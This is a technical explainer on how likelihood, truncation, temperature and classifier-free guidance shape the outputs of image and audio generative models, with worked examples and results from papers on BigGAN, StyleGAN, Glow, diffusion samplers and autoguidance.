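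They also compared each picture's likelihood with its information content, measured by its size as a PNG file. PNG compresses pictures without losing information, so a picture takes up less space if its pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours. Across 1,344 pictures, the correlation between high likelihood and small file size was 97%.

That figure probably overstates how strongly the two correlate in normal pictures. The 1,344 pictures were 192 sharp ones and six blurred sets of 192, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between sharp and blurred. In *Devil is in the Details*, the correlation between surprisal and PNG size reached 84% in a larger ImageNet model, using the density of a partly noisy version of each image. The correlation was weaker for the finished image.

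### Why detail lowers density

Fine texture is unpredictable, so the probability of a detailed scene is divided among a huge number of nearly identical pictures. Suppose a photograph includes a lawn of 10,000 pixels, and each pixel could be any of 16 shades of green without anyone noticing. There are about 10^12,000 versions of this lawn, and each gets only a tiny part of the lawn's total probability. A flat patch of one particular green has only one version, so even if just one lawn in a trillion looked like that, the flat patch would be far more probable than any particular picture of grass. For the same reason, a translation model's mode can be an empty translation.

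Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, give a general form of this argument. Suppose images consist of d numbers, and a certain kind of image makes up a fraction f of the total. If each number can vary over a range of about r within this kind, the images fill a volume of r^d and their density is f/r^d. The surprisal is therefore

$$-\log p=d\log r-\log f$$

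The density is proportional to f/r^d, so the range r affects it far more than the frequency f does. With 4,096 numbers, halving the range makes the density 2^4,096, or about 10^1,233, times as high. Images that vary half as much therefore have a lower density only if they are more than about 10^1,233 times rarer. Guth and colleagues think foreign images have high likelihoods because how often a kind of image occurs hardly affects its density.

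They also measured how much density varies among real photographs. They trained a network to compute the log-density of 64×64-pixel greyscale ImageNet pictures and applied it to 50,000 new ones. The most probable picture had about 10^14,000 times the density of the least probable. The most probable pictures showed small objects on a blank, often white background, and the least probable showed dense textures. Higher contrast lowered the density, while brightness made little difference.

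Low-density pictures appear among the 50,000 despite such a ratio, so together they must occupy a volume larger by nearly the same factor. The surprisals of these photographs are also spread more widely around their average than those of long coin sequences, so a typical set with a narrow tolerance would leave out many ordinary photographs.

Guth and colleagues tested the idea of near-identical neighbours by adding a little noise to a picture and having the network remove it. On a blank background, noise is easy to recognise and the network removes almost all of it. In a detailed texture, noise looks like more texture, so much of it stays. Dividing the remaining squared error by the variance of the noise gives an estimate of how many independent ways the picture can change slightly and still be plausible. At the same noise level, this number ranged from close to 0 to nearly the maximum of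 4,096, and it was higher for pictures with low probability density.

These densities seem to depend more on the data than on the particular network, since two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 pictures gave nearly the same density to each picture. But the networks could share a bias, and the comparison covered only real pictures, so it doesn't confirm the densities of the cartoons.

Guth and colleagues also tried to raise the density of ten pictures directly, by changing the pixels in 1,000 small steps. Five became more probable, in one case by a factor of about 10^3,400, and generally looked smoother, with some visual artefacts. The other five, which were the most probable to begin with, did not become more probable.

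### Silence from an audio model

The audio counterpart of a blank picture is silence. WaveNet, an audio model that DeepMind introduced in 2016, generates a sound wave one value at a time, much as a language model generates tokens. Greedy decoding from WaveNet produces complete silence, even when the model receives text to read aloud.

The silence probably occurs because sound waves swing above and below zero. When the model can't predict which way the wave will go next, the most probable single value is often close to zero. After a run of zeros, another zero is even more probable, so the silence continues, much as a repeated phrase does in generated text.

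Sampling at a low temperature does milder damage. Consonants such as "s", "f" and "sh" consist largely of noise, and they sound muffled if the model's samples stay too close to the most probable values. A listener can't tell one burst of this noise from another, but without one the word doesn't sound right. Grass in a photograph is similar, since no particular blade matters but a flat green surface looks wrong.

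### Using density to adjust detail

Extreme densities ruin pictures, but smaller changes in density can be useful. Among ordinary samples, those with higher density are smoother and less detailed. Karczewski and colleagues (2025) use this relationship to adjust how much detail a picture has.

The simplest method, which had been known for some years, is to multiply the initial noise by a number slightly below 1. This produces a picture of the same thing with less detail. The initial noise is Gaussian, so shrinking it toward zero raises its density, but doesn't necessarily raise the density of the finished picture. Karczewski and colleagues derived a test for whether it does. The test was positive for 97% of the starting points they tried in a CIFAR-10 model and for all of those they tried in a larger ImageNet model.

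This method doesn't let the user choose a particular density. Their second method, density guidance, does so approximately, by setting how the picture should rank among ordinary samples. The user picks a number q between 0 and 1, where 0.99 means denser than about 99% of samples. The sampler then runs without fresh noise and multiplies the score at each step by

$$\eta=1+\frac{\sqrt{2D}\;\Phi^{-1}(q)}{\lVert\sigma_t\nabla\log p_t(x)\rVert^2}$$

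D is the number of values in the image, σ_t is the current noise level, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. When q = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(q) is 0 and η is 1, which gives ordinary sampling.

The necessary change in η is small. At the start of sampling, the denominator is about D, so for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 numbers, q = 0.99 gives η ≈ 1.06 and q = 0.01 gives η ≈ 0.94. A pull 6% stronger than usual is therefore enough to aim for the smoothest 1% of samples. The cartoon sampler uses η = 2, twice the pull of the ordinary noise-free sampler, which leads far outside the range of ordinary pictures.

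Choosing a rank instead of a fixed density also avoids having to find a suitable density for each subject. In ImageNet, pictures of foxes and pictures of whistles have clearly different densities, so a value that is normal for one subject may be extreme for the other. With a text-to-image model, using a fixed density would require measuring the range for every possible prompt.

Density guidance also works with random sampling if the added noise leaves the density unchanged. Karczewski and colleagues ensure this by removing the part of the noise that points along the score. Noise added early then changes the shapes and composition of the picture, while noise added late changes only small features. The level of detail stays about the same in both cases.

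A later method for adding detail, from *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026), steers sampling with a classifier applied to the model's current prediction of the finished image. Stronger steering brought out finer details of the class without smoothing the image.

*Flat Features, Detailed Images?* (2026) changes the internal features of diffusion transformers, a common design for current image models, rather than working with density. Asking for detail in the prompt tends to even out the strength of these features across their channels, though the strongest channels mostly stay the strongest. The paper's method imitates this change with one adjustable number and needs no further training. It added visual detail even when the prompt already asked for detail.

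## What do truncation and temperature do to generated images?

Most image generators start from random numbers, so making those numbers less varied makes the images less varied. The remaining images often look better, but some kinds of image become rare or disappear.

### Redrawing extreme numbers

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, introduced BigGAN, a GAN trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. To make a picture 128 pixels wide, BigGAN takes a class label and 120 random numbers from a standard bell curve. The "truncation trick" is to redraw any number whose size exceeds a threshold until it falls within the range. A lower threshold brings the input closer to its centre, a list of zeros:

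| Threshold | Numbers redrawn, out of 120 | Usual distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 38 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 3.1 |
| 0.04 | 116 | 0.25 |

Brock and colleagues measured the effect with two scores. The Inception Score is high if a classifier is confident about what each picture shows and the pictures cover many classes. It doesn't penalise a lack of variety within a class. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the average and spread of generated pictures' features with those of real ones, and a lower FID is better. They picked three thresholds by their scores:

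| BigGAN, 128 pixels wide | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 99 | 8.7 |
| Threshold with the best FID | 127 | 7.7 |
| Threshold that matches the Inception Score of real photographs | 166 | 9.6 |
| Threshold with the highest Inception Score | 206 | 25 |

These were record scores in 2018. Light truncation improved both the Inception Score and the FID, but heavy truncation raised the Inception Score above that of real photographs and made the FID much worse.

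Truncation also ruined the images that some networks produced. Only 16% of the BigGAN variants tolerated it, rising to 60% with a training penalty that makes the generator smoother. A likely reason is that nearly all training inputs lie at a distance of about 11 from the centre, so the network has been trained on almost none near the centre.

### StyleGAN's average face

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced StyleGAN, which makes a picture in two stages. One network, f, turns 512 random numbers z into another list of 512 numbers, w. A second network turns w into a picture. StyleGAN's version of truncation computes the average w̄ of many such lists and moves each w part of the way toward it:

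$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w)$$

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.7 each w moves 30% of the way to the average. At ψ = 0 every input produces the same picture. For a model trained on FFHQ, which contains 70,000 portraits from Flickr, this picture is a sort of average face, and it looks similar in every trained network. The face is clear, whereas averaging the pixels of the portraits would give a blur.

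A negative ψ produces an "anti-face" on the other side of the average. The original face and its anti-face often differ in viewpoint, glasses, age, hair length and gender.

### The centre is not the most probable picture

Brock and colleagues write that truncated samples approach the mode of the generator's output. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) mentions the same intuition about StyleGAN. This overlooks how the generator stretches and squeezes space. For a generator that can also run backwards, Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, give the density of a picture x made from the input z:

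$$\log p(x)=\log p(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{dz}{dx}\right|$$

The last term is positive where the generator squeezes space and negative where it stretches it. Suppose a generator turns a single number z from a standard bell curve into x = e^z. The central input, 0, produces 1, where the output density is 0.40. The input −1 produces 0.37, where the output density reaches its maximum of 0.66. The input −1 is less probable than 0, but the generator packs outputs more closely around 0.37 than around 1.

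There is even less reason to think that StyleGAN's average face is the mode, because w̄ is an average and w need not be densest there. The average face also looks like an ordinary portrait, whereas a search for high-density images in diffusion models found blank and cartoon-like pictures.

### Precision and recall

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) measures fidelity and diversity separately. It measures fidelity by precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and diversity by recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

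To estimate these ranges, they use a classifier to turn 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures into lists of features. They surround each real picture with a sphere that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. A generated picture counts toward precision if it lies inside at least one of these spheres. For recall, they draw the spheres around the generated pictures and count the real pictures inside them. In symbols, with Φ_r and Φ_g for the two sets of feature lists:

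$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|\Phi_g|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi_g}f(\phi,\Phi_r),\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{|\Phi_r|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi_r}f(\phi,\Phi_g)$$

Here f(φ, Φ) is 1 if φ lies inside at least one sphere around a member of Φ, and 0 otherwise.

A small example with one feature, five pictures per set and spheres that reach only the nearest neighbour shows the effect of truncation:

| | Feature values | Precision | Recall | FID |
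|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | | | |
| Generator, ψ = 1 | −1.2, 0.4, 2, 3.6, 5.2 | 60% | 100% | 0.72 |
| Generator, ψ = 0.25 | 1.2, 1.6, 2, 2.4, 2.8 | 100% | 60% | 0.72 |

The spheres around the real pictures cover −1 to 5, so two of the untruncated generated pictures fall outside. After truncation, all five generated pictures are inside, but the spheres around the generated pictures cover only 0.8 to 3.2 and miss the real pictures at 0 and 4.

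With one feature, the FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It is the same in both cases because the untruncated pictures vary too much and the truncated ones too little, by the same amount. At ψ = 0.625 the generator would match the real pictures exactly and have an FID of 0, which illustrates how light truncation could have improved BigGAN's FID.

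The same problem occurs with real models. Two versions of StyleGAN had almost the same FID, although one made good faces with somewhat less variety and the other made faces that were nearly all defective. A third version had the best FID even though some of its faces were distorted. BigGAN's images of lemons had a good FID but very low recall. Lemons don't vary much, so missing most of their variation barely affects FID.

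As Kynkäänniemi and colleagues truncated StyleGAN more heavily, precision rose and recall fell to zero. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* repeated the experiment and found the same overall trend in precision. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023) reports that truncating StyleGAN2 at ψ = 0.5 worsened its FID from about 37 to about 81.

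Recall can also mislead, because it measures the range of the generated pictures, not how often each kind appears. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced a random subset of the w lists with the average, precision rose and recall didn't fall, even though many of the pictures were now the same average face. The FID did get worse. The best method they found moves only the outlying w lists, to the edge of a denser region. Truncating z instead of w gave a clearly worse trade-off, so the density of the random input predicts picture quality poorly.

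### Do people prefer truncated pictures?

These papers offer only indirect evidence about whether people prefer truncated images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues observe that researchers who report the FID of a full model almost always illustrate their papers with truncated samples, so researchers at least seem to prefer them. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues judged which truncation method looks best by inspecting the pictures themselves, and Brock and colleagues rely mainly on automatic scores. We can't tell from this whether ordinary viewers would prefer truncated pictures when shown a whole set, where the lack of variety is visible, or only when shown a single picture. With faces, a preference for average faces could also be mistaken for a preference for realism.

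### What disappears

Heavily truncated StyleGAN faces resemble each other in colour, pose and background. Hats and sunglasses become more common with less truncation. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also ranked untruncated faces by how close they were to real ones. The lowest-ranked faces often had hats, microphones, varied backgrounds or something in front of the face. The team suspects that the generator can't draw these features realistically, so a method that removes bad pictures also removes these features.

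Groups that are a minority in the training data also become rarer in the generated images as truncation increases. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) generated 10,000 faces at each of eleven truncation levels and used a classifier to label their perceived race. Heavier truncation led a model trained on FFHQ, a dataset of mostly white faces, to generate white faces more often. When a model was trained mostly on Black faces, the truncated faces were mostly Black.

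StyleGAN's truncation multiplies each w's distance from the average by ψ. Suppose that in one direction of w, a majority group of 80% clusters around 0 and a minority of 20% around 4, and that faces above 2 look like the minority. The average is 0.8, so at ψ = 0.3 a typical minority face moves from 4 to 0.8 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 1.76 and now looks like the majority. Truncation changes the minority's faces, whereas discarding outliers would have removed some of them.

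A requested subject can disappear in the same way. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) found that truncating flower paintings toward the average of all paintings gradually removed the flowers. Using a separate average for each subject prevented this.

### Temperature in a flow model

Multiplying Glow's input noise by a temperature T below 1 makes the samples less varied. If each of its reversible steps changes volume by the same factor everywhere, this gives an exact sample from

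$$p_T(x)\propto p(x)^{1/T^2}$$

This is because raising a standard bell curve's density to the power 1/T² gives a bell curve with standard deviation T. (The paper prints the exponent as T², which would have the opposite effect.) Kingma and Dhariwal keep the volume change constant by using "additive" layers, which only shift values. If the input is also a fixed bell curve, the centre of the noise gives the most probable picture.

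*Glow* (2018) tried temperatures from 0 to 1 on a model of celebrity faces. The pictures at the highest temperatures were noisy, possibly because the model overestimates how much real faces vary. The paper chose 0.7 as the best compromise. *Full-Glow* (2020) found an optimum of about 0.8 on its own task, judged by a network that recognises what the pictures contain.

A temperature of 0.7 raises the density of the whole picture to a power of about 2, but this still doesn't bring samples near the mode. For pictures with 196,608 numbers, the noise usually lies about 310 from the centre, compared with 443 at a temperature of 1.

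### Weaker noise in a diffusion model

An obvious way to lower a diffusion sampler's temperature is to divide the fresh noise at each step by √k, with k above 1. This works almost perfectly for data that follows a single bell curve. The variance of the samples falls by a factor of k, as it would from raising the density to the power k.

Weakening the starting noise fails for more complicated data. In *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove that no choice of starting distribution makes this method produce the true low-temperature distribution in general. In one of their examples, the data forms several separate humps of equal size. A true low temperature would narrow each hump and keep the samples evenly split among them, but weaker noise moved samples from the outer humps to the central ones.

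This happens because the humps blur together while the data is mostly noise. With too little fresh noise, samples gather near the middle, so too few are left near the outer humps when the humps separate again.

Xu and colleagues also tested the method on handwritten digits with k = 5. Of the generated digits, 40.4% were ones and 28.7% were nines, although all ten digits are about equally common in the data. This shows a loss of variety, but it is weaker evidence that the temperature is wrong. Ones vary less than other digits and probably have a higher density, so a true low temperature might favour them too.

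Weaker noise also tends to make images too smooth, because the late random steps add much of the fine texture. Without fresh noise, the method becomes the high-density sampler that produced cartoons and blurry images.

### Changing the widths or the weights

Xu and colleagues' own method makes each hump narrower without changing how common it is. It multiplies the score at each step by

$$r_t=\frac{\eta_t s^2+1}{\eta_t s^2/k+1}$$

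where η_t is the ratio of signal to noise and s is the assumed width of a hump. Early in sampling η_t is close to 0 and r_t is close to 1, so the choice between humps stays the same. Near the end r_t approaches k, which sharpens the details. On the digits, the method kept all ten about as common as in ordinary sampling.

For text-to-image models, the best setting was k = 0.93, which makes the distribution slightly flatter, not sharper:

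| Model | FID, ordinary sampling | FID, rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 22.81 | 19.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 24.77 | 22.81 |
| Flux.1 dev | 53.99 | 51.79 |

Lowering k slightly gave the pictures more detail, but lowering it too far made them noisy, and raising it made them smoother. This is the opposite of the advice for Glow, perhaps because guidance had already reduced the variety of these pictures. Sharpening helped, however, with estimating depth from a photograph, where there is one right answer, and cut the average error on one test set from 7.1% to 6.7%.

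A true temperature also changes the share of samples that fall in each hump. If three equally wide humps hold 80%, 10% and 10% of the data, squaring the density changes these shares to 97%, 1.5% and 1.5%. In *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026) aim for the reverse, to make rare kinds of picture more common.

Their method multiplies the score by k, here below 1. This alone would spread out the noise around each hump too much, so they also give the network a noise variance k times the actual one, as if the picture were less noisy than it is. For k = 0.5, the three shares should become 59%, 21% and 21%, and the method produced 64%, 17% and 19%.

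Raising the temperature had only a small effect on real image models. Li and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. The score rose by only 1% to 3% in four models, less than the reported margins of error. In two of the models, the pictures also matched the prompt or class slightly less well. Raising the temperature early visibly changed the composition, while raising it late changed only the fine details.

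## Does guidance push images toward the average or the extreme?

Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the requested subject from other images, and it also makes the results more alike. Classifier-free guidance is the standard way to get clearer but less varied pictures from a diffusion model. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced it because simpler ways to lower a diffusion model's temperature, such as weakening the noise, had produced blurry pictures. An earlier method steered sampling with a separate image classifier, and Ho and Salimans wanted the same benefit without one.

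They train a single network on labelled images but hide the label from a random share of them. The network therefore learns one score for images of the class c and another for images in general. At each step, the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two:

$$s_\gamma=\gamma\,\nabla\log p_t(x\mid c)+(1-\gamma)\,\nabla\log p_t(x)=\nabla\log p_t(x\mid c)+(\gamma-1)\,\nabla\log p_t(c\mid x)$$

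Here p_t is the density of images at noise level t, and γ is the guidance strength. The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary sampling. When γ is above 1, each step also moves the image in the direction that makes the class label more probable.

As the guidance strength γ rises, class features become clearer and the images become less varied. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that FID is best at low strengths, that the Inception Score keeps rising with γ, and that very high strengths oversaturate the colours.

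### What guidance was meant to sample

At any one noise level, the guided score is exactly the score of p_t(x|c)^γ p_t(x)^(1−γ). It is therefore tempting to assume that the finished images follow the same formula without the noise:

$$p(x\mid c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}\ \propto\ p(x\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)^{\gamma-1}$$

This density favours images that are common in the class and easy to recognise as members of it. Ho and Salimans computed it for three classes with bell-shaped distributions in a plane. As γ rose, each class's distribution moved away from the other two and shrank.

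Actual guided samples go further than this. In the earlier example of men's and women's heights, guiding a sampler toward "man" gives these medians:

| γ | Intended density | Guided samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 cm | 178 cm |
| 4 | 182 cm | 187 cm |
| 10 | 184 cm | 196 cm |

The last column assumes perfect scores and a sampler without fresh noise. Let x be the distance from the midpoint between the two averages, in standard deviations, and let s be the strength of the signal, which rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished height). Each sample starts as a random number from a standard bell curve and then follows

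$$\frac{dx}{ds}=m\,\bigl[1+(\gamma-1)\,(1-\tanh(s\,m\,x))\bigr]$$

where m = 6.5/7 is the distance from the midpoint to the men's average (6.5 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 7). Without guidance, the bracket is 1 and every number simply moves up by m. Guidance adds a push toward tallness, which is at full strength at the start and fades as the sample becomes clearly male. It also reduces variety. At γ = 4, the middle 68% of heights span about 8 centimetres, compared with 14 without guidance.

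*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that for two bell curves like these, guided samples keep moving outward as γ rises, at least as fast as the square root of γ − 1 once γ is large. The peak of the intended density moves only about as fast as the logarithm of γ.

### Noise first, reweighting second

Sampling the intended density would require reweighting the clean images first, then adding noise and finding the score at each noise level. Guidance instead reweights densities that already contain noise, which gives different scores. For example, suppose x is a person's height and c is "man". A person 190 centimetres tall is almost certainly a man, so reweighting by p(c|x) hardly affects that height. But a very noisy version of that height could easily have come from a woman's height, so guidance still pushes it up.

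Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the distribution that a guided sampler without fresh noise actually follows:

$$p(x\mid c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma(\gamma-1)}{2}\int g(t)^2\,\bigl\lVert\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid c)-\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\bigr\rVert^2dt\right)$$

(up to a constant). The integral runs along the sampler's path from noise to the image x, and g sets how fast noise enters at each time. An image becomes rarer if the scores with and without the label differ greatly along its path.

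In an example from Chidambaram and colleagues, this correction accounts for the entire effect of guidance. Suppose one class consists of numbers between 1 and 2 and the other of numbers between −2 and −1. For the positive class, p(c|x) is 1 everywhere between 1 and 2, and raising it to any power leaves it at 1. The intended density is therefore the same at every guidance strength, yet guided samples gather near 2, the edge farthest from the other class.

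This happens because a noisy value such as 0.3 could have come from either class. Guidance adds a push proportional to

$$(\gamma-1)\;P(\text{other class}\mid x_t)\;\bigl(E[x_0\mid x_t,\text{this class}]-E[x_0\mid x_t,\text{other class}]\bigr)$$

The last factor is the gap between the expected clean values for each class. The push is strong while the sample might belong to the wrong class and disappears once it clearly doesn't. If γ is large, the push carries the sample past 2 before it fades. The ordinary score then pulls the sample back, but the sample reaches the interval too late to move further in.

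Chidambaram and colleagues call this a drift toward "archetypes", the points farthest from the other class. These have the same p(c|x) as every other point in the interval. The proof covers the limit of extreme guidance, and its constants are so loose that it is informative only for γ above about 10^4,000. But in their simulation of two square-shaped classes in a plane, samples already gathered visibly on the side away from the other class at γ = 4.

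The drift may depend on the kind of noise. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) studies models whose noise hides tokens instead of gradually changing numbers. For a single token, guidance samples the intended density exactly and doesn't change classes that don't overlap. With two tokens, it generally no longer samples that density.

### How strong guidance leaves the data

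With perfect scores, the samples in the interval example always come back. But a real network learns its scores from noisy training images, and almost none of those lie as far out as a strongly guided sample goes. Its errors that far out barely affect the training objective, so training does little to correct them.

Chidambaram and colleagues constructed a case where this is fatal. They replaced both scores with −x beyond a certain distance R and left them correct everywhere else. Without fresh noise, a sample changes at the rate x plus the guided score, and beyond R this is

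$$x+\gamma(-x)-(\gamma-1)(-x)=0$$

A sample that gets that far stops moving and ends up outside both intervals. If R is large enough, noisy data almost never reaches it, so the average error of the scores can be arbitrarily small. A large enough γ will still carry nearly every sample there. This worst case was constructed for the proof, so it shows that small errors can ruin strongly guided samples but not how often they do.

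The team also looked for the swing out and back in real models. On handwritten digits, strong guidance produced the swing, and the best-looking digits came from γ = 4, the largest tested strength that didn't cause it. On ImageNet, with classifier guidance, samples moved steadily away from the other classes and didn't come back even at γ = 25. The pictures looked best at γ = 5, the highest setting that kept every pixel value within the range an image file can store. Higher settings introduced visual oddities.

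### Concentration around the zero-noise image

Pfrommer and colleagues start from a different model of the data, for which they can write down the guided distribution at any strength. Images of the requested class form several clusters with centres μ_k, like photographs of a fox facing left and a fox facing right. The unlabelled distribution is a single bell-shaped hump centred on μ̄. All the clusters have the same shape and spread Σ as this hump, and their centres are equally far from μ̄. The guided density is then proportional to

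$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma-1}{2\gamma}\lVert z(x)\rVert^2\right)\ \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N\bigl(x;\ \bar\mu+\gamma(\mu_k-\bar\mu),\ \gamma\Sigma\bigr)$$

where π_k is the share of cluster k and z(x) is the starting noise that leads to the image x, measured in units of the shared spread.

The sum describes magnification, because each cluster moves γ times as far from the unlabelled average. The exponential describes concentration around the image the sampler produces from starting noise of exactly zero. This concentration arises because the guided equations would give the magnified clusters only if the starting noise had γ times its usual variance. With ordinary noise, the starting points are too close to zero, so images that grow from weak noise are overrepresented. Guidance here acts like truncation in a GAN, which moves the random input closer to its centre, except that guidance leaves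 the input unchanged.

In the one-dimensional example, the clusters are centered at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. At γ = 3, magnification alone would put the median of the right-hand cluster at 9, but concentration reduces it to about 8.1. With both effects, the middle 68% of that cluster spans 2.7 units, compared with 2 before guidance and 3.5 with magnification alone.

Even very strong guidance can't squeeze all the samples into a single image, so concentration also has a limit. The exponential factor falls off from the zero-noise image no faster than a bell curve with variance γ/(γ − 1), which is always above 1 in units of the shared spread.

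The researchers tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX Klein and their own ImageNet models, with 10,000 pictures per prompt or class at each guidance strength. They grouped the pictures into clusters and measured each picture's position along the line from the unlabelled average to its cluster's average at γ = 12. Stronger guidance moved pictures along this line but not along random directions. This is weak evidence, because they had used strongly guided pictures to choose the line and made the random directions perpendicular to it. The clusters also became lopsided, with a longer tail toward the centre, which matched a more demanding prediction.

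They also tested whether zero noise predicts which kind of picture becomes more common as the guidance strength γ rises. Starting from zero noise often gave flat or striped images, so they instead removed only the noise's coarse patterns, which determine the overall layout. This produced canonical, centred compositions. They then chose prompts with two common outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, and generated 512 pictures per prompt at each strength. As γ rose, more pictures showed the outcome produced by the noise without coarse patterns, although some variety remained even at γ = 12. The main results cover the five prompts with the largest increases, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

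### Two analyses with different assumptions

Chidambaram et al. and Pfrommer et al. agree that guidance does not sample from the intended density, even with perfect scores, and that it moves samples away from what the model would produce without the label. They disagree about how much variety remains. In the interval example, nearly all samples end up at one edge as γ grows, but in the cluster model the concentration is bounded and several clusters can survive.

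Much of the difference comes from what they assume about the unlabelled distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues assume it is an exact mixture of the two classes, so guidance stops pushing a sample once it is clearly in the right class. Pfrommer and colleagues assume a single broad peak that doesn't reflect the clusters at all, so guidance keeps pushing until sampling ends. In their example, samples end up around 8 although the real data lies near 3, even when the equations are solved exactly.

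The cluster model better fits the poor quality of real unlabelled models. One ImageNet model has an FID of 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without. But Pfrommer and colleagues admit that a shared spread is unrealistic, because images in general should vary much more than images of one class. They also expect that a better unlabelled model might make guidance less useful.

### Does guidance work by removing errors?

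Guidance may improve pictures mainly because one of the two predictions is worse than the other. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) argues that image models, like language models, spread their probability too widely because training mostly penalises them for giving real examples too little probability. Some samples then land between or beyond the real images and look broken. The unlabelled model has a harder task and spreads its probability even more widely, so moving away from its prediction moves samples back toward the real data.

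Suppose real values have a standard deviation of 1, the model has learned 1.2 and a weaker model has learned 1.5, all with the same average. Guiding the better model away from the weaker one, without fresh noise, gives samples with a standard deviation of

$$1.2\times\left(\frac{1.2}{1.5}\right)^{\gamma-1}$$

At γ = 1.8 this is almost exactly 1, so the two errors cancel. At γ = 3 it is 0.77, which is too narrow. Guidance pushes toward the average here because the two models differ only in spread. In the example of men's heights, the two models have different centers, so guidance pushes toward the extreme.

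Karras and colleagues separated the two effects with a method they call autoguidance. It keeps the formula for guidance but replaces the unlabelled prediction with that of a smaller, less trained version of the same model, which receives the same label. If guidance helped only by strengthening the label, this should do nothing. Instead it gave better FIDs than ordinary guidance on ImageNet pictures 512 pixels wide:

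| Method | Small model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| Classifier-free guidance at some noise levels only | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 1.25 |

Autoguidance also works without labels, and in that setting it lowered the small model's FID from 11.67 to 3.86. It produced a wider range of compositions than ordinary guidance, which turned an unusual picture of a palace into an idealised one as the guidance grew stronger.

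For autoguidance to work, the weaker model must make the same kinds of mistakes as the better one. Karras and colleagues tested this by deliberately damaging a good model. Randomly switching off 5% of its internal signals (dropout) worsened the FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding this model with a version that had 10% dropout brought the FID back to 2.55. Guidance gave a similar recovery when both models had extra noise added to their input instead. But it didn't help when one model had dropout and the other had extra noise.

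An explanation based on outliers also fits a result from *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025). Guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the probability a classifier gives to the intended class c for picture x, but it doesn't make every picture easier to recognise. Pictures with low probabilities affect this average most, since one with a probability of 1% adds as much to it as a hundred with a probability of 100%.

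### Later tests of autoguidance

*Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) found that neither strengthening the label nor correcting the prediction fully explains guidance. At high noise levels, the difference between the labelled and unlabelled predictions was fifteen times the model's own error and was almost entirely label information. Guidance there made the FID worse. At low noise levels, the difference was smaller than the model's error, and guidance improved the FID by 4% to 10%. This supports Karras and colleagues, because guidance helped where the model's error was relatively large.

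However, guidance can improve the finished images while making each separate prediction less accurate. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the recommended guidance strength increased the prediction error, as measured by the training objective, at every step, by up to a factor of four. If guidance simply corrected errors, the guided prediction should be closer to the clean image than the ordinary one.

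Autoguidance can also oversaturate images. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that colours become too strong once γ exceeds about 2. The part of each guidance update that only lengthens or shortens the existing prediction accounts for 50% to 60% of the update's size. The paper's remedy works on this part directly and needs no extra run of the model.

Finding a suitable weak model can also be difficult. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes switching on dropout in the main model to get a weaker version without more training, although Karras and colleagues had no success when they artificially damaged a normal model. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) applied autoguidance to diffusion models that write text. It worked only when the weak model was a version saved before the entropy of the model's output rose sharply during training.

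## When is a more probable output better than a typical one?

A more probable output can be much better than a typical one if the errors in a distribution vary a lot. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a perfect model of 100-word stories whose writers misspell each word with probability 1/10. A sample then has ten misspellings on average. The probability that it has none is

$$0.9^{100}\approx 2.7\times10^{-5}$$

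or about 1 in 38,000. (The paper prints 10^-100, which is the probability of misspelling all 100 words.) Yet the mode has no misspellings, because correcting a word always makes the story at least nine times as probable. This is the biased coin again, except that here people want the equivalent of all heads.

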